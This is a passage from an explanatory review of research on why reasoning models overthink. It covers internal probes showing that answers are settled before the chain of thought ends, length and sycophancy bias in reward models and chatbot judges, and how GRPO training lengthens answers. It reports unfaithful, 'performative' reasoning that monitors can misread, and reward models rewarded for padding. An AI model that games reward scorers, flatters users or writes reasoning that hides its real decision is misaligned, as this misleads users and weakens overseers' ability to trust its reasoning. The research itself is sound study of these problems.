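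However, these models differ in training as well as size. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the others learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Low accuracy can also mean that the probe is bad, not that the model is undecided. In the 14-billion-parameter model, probes on most layers couldn't detect the answer early on, possibly because the probes' training was unstable.

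### Changes of course

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "aha" and then seem to change direction. If all long reasoning were for show, such remarks should be about equally common whether or not the answer is already settled. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every step in which a model corrected itself, had a sudden realization or questioned its earlier reasoning. They then selected the replies in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, this was 215 of 522 replies.

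Changes of course were less than half as common in these confident replies, at 0.020 per step versus 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, 0.053 versus 0.096. So these remarks give some indication of whether the model's answer is settled, and at least some of the long reasoning reflects real uncertainty.

The paper's abstract goes further, stating that the changes occur "almost exclusively" in replies with large shifts in internal belief. The rates don't support this. Even in the confident replies, DeepSeek-R1 made such a remark about once every 50 steps. The other group also includes replies without a large shift, in which the probe stayed at, say, 80% throughout.

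The models' remarks questioning their earlier reasoning also did not reliably coincide with a shift in the probability of the leading option. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points, then checked the next ten steps for such remarks. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to question its earlier reasoning after a shift as at other times. It showed no such pattern on GPQA, and the results for GPT-OSS depended on the test set and on how many steps the researchers checked.

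In one clear case, the later reasoning was necessary even though the answer had looked settled. The question asked what a short print command would output in Python 3. The probe at first predicted option B, which follows the rules of Python 2, and its confidence in B rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 considered the options. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe then switched to the correct answer.

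### Stopping when the probe is confident

A probe that detects when an answer is settled could also stop the reasoning at that point. Boppana and colleagues report that this reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. The trade-off depends on how confident the probe must be before the reasoning stops. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and its article about the study, *Reasoning Theater*, gives these results for a 95% confidence threshold.

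| Test set | Model | Share of original accuracy kept | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 67.7% |
| MMLU | GPT-OSS-120B | 94.9% | 61.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 100.8% | 33.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 26.1% |

Accuracy drops noticeably on MMLU. A model that originally scored 90% would fall to about 87% if it kept 96.7% of its accuracy, and to about 85% if it kept 94.9%. The small gain on GPQA is roughly one question, so it could easily be chance. The Python question shows how a confident probe can cause an error, since a 90% threshold could have stopped DeepSeek-R1 while the wrong option was still its most likely answer.

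These results are nevertheless better than those of most stopping rules that rely on repeated forced answers. The comparison is rough, because those rules were tested on mathematics problems with open-ended answers, while the probe only chose among four letters. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, which users of a commercial model don't have.

### What a decodable answer shows

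When a probe predicts the final answer early, it could be detecting the next option the model will mention rather than a decision the model has already made, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. A model that is about to write "option B" must have information about B in its activations, whether it is going to choose B or reject it.

To distinguish the option a model is about to mention from its final answer, researchers trained a separate probe to predict each from the same activations. In an artificial reasoning task, they tested both probes at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, first named a wrong candidate. The probes predicted the next mention correctly 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The final answer became easy to predict only just before the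 model wrote it. Sixteen tokens earlier, accuracy was still at chance.

This test used the activations for a single token, and such probes also failed for Boppana and colleagues. When Han and colleagues switched to an attention probe and used MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B, the result reversed. The probe's accuracy beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points for the final answer, but by only 23 points for the next mention. It could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12% of the time. The probe was therefore detecting the answer the model was going to give, not solving the question itself.

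These results make it more likely that the probes in *Reasoning Theater* really found the final answer. But Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't tell which change reversed the result. They also stress that predicting an answer doesn't show when the model became committed to it. A probe could correctly predict an answer that the model might still change.

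Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models decide whether to use an external tool, such as a search engine. A simple probe could predict this choice, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations along the direction the probe had found, the choice flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified its new choice. So, at least for this kind of decision, an early signal can influence both what a model does and how it explains it. The low end of the range shows that in some settings the signal rarely determined the choice.

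### Whether "performative" is the right word

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning a performance when the text reads like an attempt to work out an answer that the activations already contain. Goodfire adds that the term isn't meant to accuse models of deception, and that it may be rational for a confident model to keep reasoning if only accuracy matters. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can create this situation, since it usually doesn't penalize extra checking.

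The prompts are another possible explanation for the gap. The researchers asked both models to analyse each question step by step before answering, and they ran GPT-OSS at high reasoning effort. A model that then reviews all four options is doing what the user asked, even if the review doesn't affect its answer. Repeating the test with the question alone would show how much of the gap remains.

Habit would also produce the same probe results. A model that had learned to write out a solution to every question would do so even if its answer was already settled and no one was going to read the solution. The study didn't vary who the reader was, so it can't distinguish habit from an effort to look thorough.

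Boppana and colleagues compare reasoning models to uncooperative speakers. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow four maxims: they give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what they have evidence for, stay relevant, and express themselves clearly. Boppana and colleagues argue that rewards for correct answers tend to favour relevance and truth, because irrelevant or false steps make a correct answer less likely. Those rewards do little to encourage brevity or clarity. This would explain why chains of thought usually stay on topic but run too long and don't show that the model has already settled on an answer. A monitor that assumes the model is a cooperative speaker will then misread its chain of thought.

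The comparison attributes the fault to training, which is a more plausible cause than a wish to impress. The researchers acknowledge that it has limits. DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded more than correctness, and the comparison doesn't explain well why models sometimes give false reasons for their answers. It also still treats the chain of thought as addressed to a listener.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares a model's reasoning text to a person mumbling to themselves to jog their memory. What the words mean hardly matters, as long as they make the right answer easier to retrieve. On this view, the text was never an explanation, so unnecessary reasoning is neither a performance nor a poor explanation.

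### Reasoning length and problem difficulty

If the length of reasoning is largely a habit, it should depend more on what the model saw in training than on how much work a problem takes. Palod, Stechly and colleagues in Kambhampati's group tested this in *Performative Thinking?* (2025) by training a small model from scratch to find routes through mazes, where the necessary work can be counted exactly. Boppana and colleagues cite this study for the idea of performative reasoning.

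The count comes from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each square n that it reaches, A\* adds the number of moves taken so far, g(n), to an estimate of the moves still needed, h(n). It then explores from the square with the lowest total,

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Palod and colleagues wrote out each A\* operation as text, using "create" for a newly found square and "close" for an explored one. They measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations A\* needs to solve it. In their example, the goal is four moves from the start in an open grid, and A\* needs 25 operations to find the route.

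Researchers generated 500,000 mazes, all with Wilson's algorithm, and trained a model on each maze together with the operations of the A\* search algorithm and the correct route. The model solved 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same type, and the length of its reasoning roughly followed the number of operations A\* needed. On 100 open grids with no walls between start and goal, it produced a valid route for only five, and on some of the easiest grids it wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit. On another type of maze, with randomly placed walls, the length of its reasoning was not visibly related to difficulty.

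Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of the reasoning depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, and that what looks like extra effort on hard problems is approximate recall. Their experiment shows that unfamiliarity alone can cause runaway reasoning, in a model with no users or human feedback. However, an open grid is easy for A\* but not for a model that has never seen one. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, reports that a model trained the same way solved none of 1,000 mazes with randomly placed walls. The link between length and difficulty therefore disappeared on a task the model couldn't do, unlike when DeepSeek-R1 answers an easy question correctly after pages of reasoning.

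*Beyond Semantics* also tested whether the content of the reasoning matters. A model trained on A\* operations copied from unrelated mazes solved 83.3% of the Wilson mazes, slightly more than the 79.9% solved by a model trained on each maze's own operations. A model trained on routes alone solved 10%. Reasoning text can therefore improve answers without describing how to reach them. Text that tells a reader nothing new may still be necessary, so it is better to test whether removing it changes the answer.

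Larger models trained with reinforcement learning show a closer link between reasoning length and difficulty than the maze models, which learned only by imitation. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues that compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across seven tasks, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Imitation seems to weaken the link. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), the correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 but averaged 0.34 for models distilled from it.

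A correlation between the length of a model's reasoning and human effort doesn't show that the model needed the reasoning. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and, in one condition, removed it. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. They suggest that models write more on hard problems because their training data paired hard problems with longer solutions. The model also used about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as double-digit ones, though people took longer to add the double-digit ones.

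Hu and Wang tested GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller version on easier and harder arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as the number of digits or the need to carry. The models reasoned longer on the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny. This is evidence against a fixed template that makes every reply equally long, but a model could still have learned from its training a habit of writing a little more whenever a problem has an extra number in it.

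Newer models can also adjust the length of their reasoning to the task. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on problems that, in theory, require more reasoning as they get larger. The model's token count grew in proportion to the size of the problem, and its accuracy was almost perfect. On three simpler tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, it used far fewer tokens, and the count often stopped growing as the problems got larger. Even this shorter reasoning was mostly unnecessary for some of these tasks, including finding the largest number, because models could reach almost perfect accuracy with reasoning switched off.

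## Reward models that prefer longer answers

Chiang and Lee suspected that length bias in reward models had made the 2023 chatbots overreason, but to test this they had to use other chatbots in place of reward models. Researchers have since tested actual reward models and found that early ones strongly favored longer answers. Several newer ones do so much less, and can even score a padded correct answer below a wrong one.

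### From a rater's choice to a longer answer

The bias can arise when raters choose between two answers to the same request. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it blamed the chatbot's wordiness partly on trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

The reward model then learns to predict these choices. It reads a request x and an answer y and produces a score, r(x, y). Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, give the standard pairwise loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. If the rater chose answer y₁ over answer y₂, the loss for that comparison is

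−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a rater would choose y₁. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If y₁ scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If y₁ scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

Nothing in this formula tells the reward model why the rater chose y₁, so any feature that winning answers tend to share will help to reduce the loss. In the human preference data that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used for testing, the longer answer won 58% of the comparisons. Imagine a reward model that can detect only which answer is longer. It minimizes its loss by giving the longer answer an advantage of d points, where σ(d) = 0.58, so

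d = log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32.

The longer answer gets a small advantage in every comparison, including the 42% where the rater chose the shorter one.

Training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, as OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes. If an extra paragraph usually raises the score, the model learns to add one more often. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model. This limits the lengthening but leaves the incentive in place, so even a modest preference among raters for longer answers can steadily push the model to write more.

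Zhao and colleagues found that reward model scores rose steeply with length among short answers and levelled off among long ones, in some cases dipping slightly for the longest.

### A reward for length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed how far this process could go in early RLHF. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings. In WebGPT, human raters compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, website users voted on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote a good and a bad reply in each conversation on request.

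RLHF made answers longer in all three settings and raised their reward. To find out how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide. A rise in reward within a group must come from something other than length, and the rest of the gain comes from a shift towards groups with longer answers. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so length explained about 98% of the gain.

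| Setting | Comparisons won by the longer answer | Tokens per answer, before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 98% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 47% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 73% |

The WebGPT figure is the least reliable, because answers had more than doubled in length and few fell into the same length groups as the earlier answers. With a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, answers averaged 120 tokens, and length still explained about 85% of a much smaller gain. On Stack, answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so there was less room for length to matter.

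Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

1 − |len(y)/L − 1|,

where len(y) is the length of the answer and L is a target length. The reward is highest when the answer has exactly the target length, which the researchers set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI's language models, compared the results with answers from the model before RLHF.

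| Setting | Win rate with the learned reward model | Win rate with the length formula |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

The simulated raters may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, training with the length formula produced answers averaging only 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but had a win rate of only 48%. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. This would mean that some of the added text was useful. The experiment is stronger evidence that the learned reward models were poor, since training with them improved the answers no more than training with a formula that only counts tokens.

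The researchers also rebalanced the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this reduced the correlation between length and reward score among answers to the same question from 0.55 to −0.09. A language model trained with the new reward model averaged 148 tokens per answer, fewer than it had before RLHF, and simulated raters preferred its answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. In this setting, then, the imbalance in the preference data was largely responsible for RLHF making answers longer.

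Rebalancing worked less well elsewhere. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On WebGPT, it disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. That reward model seems to have learned mostly to judge answers by their length.

### Changing one feature at a time

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that the reward model favors length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by changing one feature of an answer while trying to keep the rest the same. It studied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

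GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add more of one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite and the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For sycophancy, the questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the first rewrite was more agreeable.

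Four reward models scored the pairs. For each feature, three people also judged 100 pairs, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. "Disagreement" in the table is the share of pairs on which a reward model's choice differed from the majority's.

| Added feature | Reward models chose the altered answer | People chose the altered answer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | between 26% and 44% |
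| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |

The disagreement on length must be between 26.4% and about 44%. The lower bound is the gap between 60.1% and 33.7%, and the upper bound follows from the average of 39.4% over all five features.

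The reward models chose the longer answer nearly twice as often as people did. Training a language model with them would therefore encourage it to add words that most people don't want, even though reward models are supposed to represent what users like. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer no more often than people did, but they often chose it in different pairs.

The study also tested the chatbots GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did, and their preferences on length also differed strongly from people's. A developer who uses chatbots to label preference data could therefore introduce both biases.

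The paper's agreement scores imply that all three people made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, so the overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable than the majority choice on any one pair. The longer answers also sometimes differed in more than length. In one example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise became a dense one about "muscular fortification" and cortisol, which a person could reject for its style.

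Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on examples in which the altered answer lost. For length, this lowered the rate at which they chose the longer answer by about 15 percentage points, bringing it much closer to the human rate. Disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. The reward models chose longer answers less often overall, but did not clearly get better at predicting when people want one.

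### Newer reward models and padded mathematics

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove length bias from their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K's school mathematics problems to test four of these models and a 2023 model based on the language model DeBERTa.

For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B generated a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The reward models scored all three. The table shows how often the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one, first in its concise form and then in its padded form.

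| Reward model | Concise correct solution beat the wrong one | Padded correct solution beat the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. It scored high in the second column because it chose the long solution, which happened to be correct. The newer models had the opposite problem. On at least 25% of the problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the correct solution above the incorrect one until the correct one was padded, so the padding must have lowered its score.

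The test shows that padding a correct solution often made the newer models score it below a wrong one. It doesn't show how often they would choose the concise version over the padded one, because it didn't compare the two directly. Some of the drop in score may also have been deserved, since a fairly small model did the padding and could have added mistakes or confusing explanations.

A second test used ordinary answers instead of deliberately padded ones. The researchers generated 64 answers to each question and measured the correlation between length and score within each set. On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models. On open-ended requests, it was 0.17 for DeBERTa, between 0.07 and 0.13 for three of the newer models, and −0.06 for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

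Normal variation in the length of mathematics answers barely affected the newer reward models' scores. The models penalized heavy padding, but on open-ended requests they mostly still favored longer answers slightly. Across a broad benchmark, all five models tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations between length and score from 0.27 to 0.61. But these correlations mix requests that need long answers with requests that don't, so they are a poorer guide to what a language model would learn.

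Fein and colleagues also found that length had a simple form inside the reward models. They averaged the activations for padded correct solutions and for concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed that direction from the activations h of each new answer:

h − (p · h)p.

After this change, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the padded correct solution over the wrong one 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. DeBERTa's figure fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that it had been relying on length. Results for concise solutions changed little. The same technique couldn't remove excessive agreement with users without side effects, so the two biases seem to take different forms in these models.

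Removing a length bias can create other faults. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted points for every token. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The researchers argue that the penalty redirected the model towards other features that the reward model scores highly, including a confident tone.

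### Whether people share the bias

Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of human raters. In their first experiment, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to three creative writing requests, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. This could have been good judgement, since a longer blog post may be better.

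They therefore used Anthropic's collection of conversations in which human raters had already picked the more helpful assistant. The raters also tended to choose longer answers, and GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they did. When they chose the shorter answer, GPT-4 agreed much less often, because it still tended to pick the longer one. GPT-4 thus preferred longer answers more consistently than the raters did.

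This result seems to conflict with that of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose raters chose the longer answer only a third of the time. A likely explanation is the difference in method. In naturally occurring pairs, the longer answer often covers more, and raters may choose it for that reason, whereas a rewriter who stretches a single answer adds little to it. A reward model trained on naturally occurring pairs could learn to favor length itself, and then reward padding too.

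The way developers collect preferences may also exaggerate them. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people trusted responses with explanations more than those without when they ranked them side by side. The difference disappeared when they rated each response alone, which is closer to how people normally use a chatbot. Preference training relies on side-by-side comparisons, so it could pick up a preference that users seldom notice.

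Longer explanations seem to make people more confident in an answer, whether or not that confidence is justified. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers varied the length of the explanation separately from how sure it sounded. Some responses gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about 9 words. The short explanations had a median of 24 or 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones between 64 and 115.

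People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 50% with guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

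Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, so they may have had little besides length to judge the answers by. An expert could find a mistake in a long explanation more easily than in a bare answer. The study also measured confidence rather than preference, though raters are probably more inclined to choose an answer they are more confident in.

Other studies support the general point but compare answers that have an explanation with answers that have none. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

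People can prefer longer answers without enjoying reading a model's reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation and found that people rated reasoning traces the least helpful, with 56.5% of responses favourable. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that a model wrote separately to justify the answer. Lengthening a model's explanation would therefore do more to make it look thorough than lengthening its chain of thought.

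### Visible answers and unscored reasoning

The experiments on reward models all concern answers that a user would see. Their results apply well to the 2023 chatbots, which wrote their chain of thought as part of the answer. A reward model that gave higher scores to longer answers would also have rewarded extra steps, so length bias is a plausible cause of the needless arithmetic that Chiang and Lee found.

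Reward models' preference for longer answers is a weaker explanation for overreasoning in reasoning models, which write their reasoning separately from the answer, often where the user can't see it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, there may be no reward model scoring the reasoning. A reward model could still have an indirect effect, for example if developers start from a chatbot that RLHF has made wordy, or if answers that score well tend to follow longer reasoning. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

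## How reinforcement learning lengthens reasoning on easy questions

Models often reason at greater length as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards goes on, even though the training usually rewards only the final answer. Part of the growth comes from GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, which penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. That doesn't explain why models also write more on questions they already get right every time. A more plausible explanation is that habits learned on hard questions carry over to easy ones.

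### How GRPO scores an answer

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, and DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, where "answer" means the whole text, including the reasoning. The checking program gives each answer a reward R, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group to get the answer's advantage:

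Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where std(R) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An answer that did better than the group's average has a positive advantage, and one that did worse has a negative advantage. An older algorithm, PPO, often trains a second model to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the cost of the second model.

Training then adjusts the model to increase

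(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(rᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ).

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The ratio rᵢₜ is the probability that the updated model gives to token t, divided by the probability the token had when the model wrote the answer. The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow range around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that no single update changes the model too much. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so each token has a weight of Aᵢ/|oᵢ|. A positive weight makes the token more likely in future, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

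GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, so it rewards a needless check as much as the step that solved the problem ten paragraphs earlier.

### A smaller penalty for long wrong answers

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question and earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If each pair contains one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, the division by length produces these weights:

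| Answer | Advantage | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

Both wrong answers have the same total penalty, but the long one spreads it over ten times as many tokens. Whether an answer continues depends on each token the model generates, so the penalty per token matters. If the long answer went on because the model kept writing "wait", training discourages each "wait" only a tenth as strongly as it discourages a token in the short answer. When both answers are right, training favors the short one, because each of its tokens gets ten times as much encouragement.

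Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this effect and predicted that GRPO would favor short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that, as a result, training only on right answers should shorten answers and training only on wrong ones should lengthen them. Models get most easy questions right, so the effect does not directly encourage overreasoning on those questions.

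Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards introduces a second bias. When a model gets a question almost always right or almost always wrong, the rewards vary little, so the division enlarges the advantages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, notes that this gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, although questions the model gets right about half the time are more informative.

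The corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The advantage becomes

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R),

and the sum over tokens has the same constant divisor for every answer, such as the maximum length allowed. With a constant of 1,000, every token in a wrong answer from the example above would have a weight of −0.0005, whether the answer had 100 tokens or 1,000.

### Evidence for the length effect

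Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, on competition mathematics with both versions of the algorithm, ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The reward depended only on the final answer, so human preference for long answers played no part in this stage of training. Answers grew longer under both versions as the rewards rose. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the rewards began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with ordinary GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

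The researchers saw a similar contrast in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics. They also checked five public PPO training programs and found that all five divided the loss by the length of the answer, although the PPO formula doesn't. Some earlier reports of reasoning growing longer under PPO may therefore reflect the same effect.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, tested the effect on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They trained another copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and measured its answers to new puzzles. Wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while right answers became slightly longer. When they trained the model only on its right answers, both kinds stayed about the same length. They conclude that the way GRPO divides credit among tokens is the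 main cause of longer answers.

Wrong answers grew longer, as predicted, but right answers also grew slightly longer, which doesn't fit the prediction. The model trained with GRPO solved 71.4% of the puzzles, compared with 53.6% for the model trained only on right answers. Learning from wrong answers therefore improved accuracy as well as adding length, and some of the added length may have been useful.

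Answers can also grow longer without the division by length. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, using a version of GRPO that gives every token equal weight regardless of answer length. Its average answer to competition problems still grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200.

GRPO can also make answers shorter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about sound ended up writing almost no reasoning, apparently because short answers earned the reward just as well. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* applied GRPO to three Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length, and their reasoning became 2% to 9% shorter. Whether answers grow therefore depends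 on the task and on how long the model's reasoning was before training.

### Longer answers to questions already solved

If a model gets every attempt at a question right, every reward is 1. No answer did better or worse than the average, so every advantage is zero. The question then has no effect on the model, so GRPO should not make its answers to that question longer or shorter.

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected questions that a model answered correctly on every attempt at the start of training. The model's answers to these questions grew longer as training went on, an effect the researchers call "length shift".

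A model might occasionally get one of these questions wrong later in training, which would give it a nonzero advantage for that group. But Wu and colleagues saw the same growth on test questions that were not used in training, so the model must have learned to write longer answers from other questions.

One explanation is that the model uses the same parameters for easy and hard questions. On hard questions, pausing to doubt or check a step can lead to the right answer, so reinforcement learning makes such pauses more likely. The model then also pauses on easy questions, and each pause tends to start another stretch of reasoning.

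To test this, Wu and colleagues counted "reasoning words" such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps". During training, the counts rose on both easy and hard questions, but more on the hard ones. This fits their explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because their list also includes ordinary words such as "then", "next" and "some", which any longer text will contain more of. The share of the listed words in each answer would have been a better measure than the count.

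The habit of self-correction seems to come from pretraining, and reinforcement learning appears to have made it more frequent. Liu and colleagues found self-correction in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one reply about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking." DeepSeek-R1-Zero corrected itself more often, but the answers in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate than its others.

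GRPO's advantages may help hard questions dominate what the model learns. Zhu and colleagues calculated the advantages for groups of five answers. A right answer has an advantage of +1.79 if it is the only one in its group, but only +0.45 if four are right. A right answer to a hard question therefore counts four times as much as one to an easy question. Removing the division by the standard deviation would not change this ratio, because it comes from subtracting the group's average.

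Zhu and colleagues then measured how closely Qwen3-8B's answers resembled the text it writes with reasoning switched on. On average, a right answer scored higher than 57.8% of all the answers if it was the only right one in its group, but higher than only 40.5% if its group had four right answers. The right answers that counted most in training were therefore the ones most like long reasoning. This supports the idea of spillover, although they didn't test whether spillover made answers to easy questions longer.

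Wu and colleagues also saw longer answers to solved questions when they trained the same starting model by supervised learning, in which a model imitates written solutions and earns no rewards. This agrees with the earlier finding that 50 replies from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to lengthen another model's answers. Supervised learning can therefore cause the spillover too. This is less surprising than the growth under GRPO, because a model that imitates long solutions will probably write more on everything.

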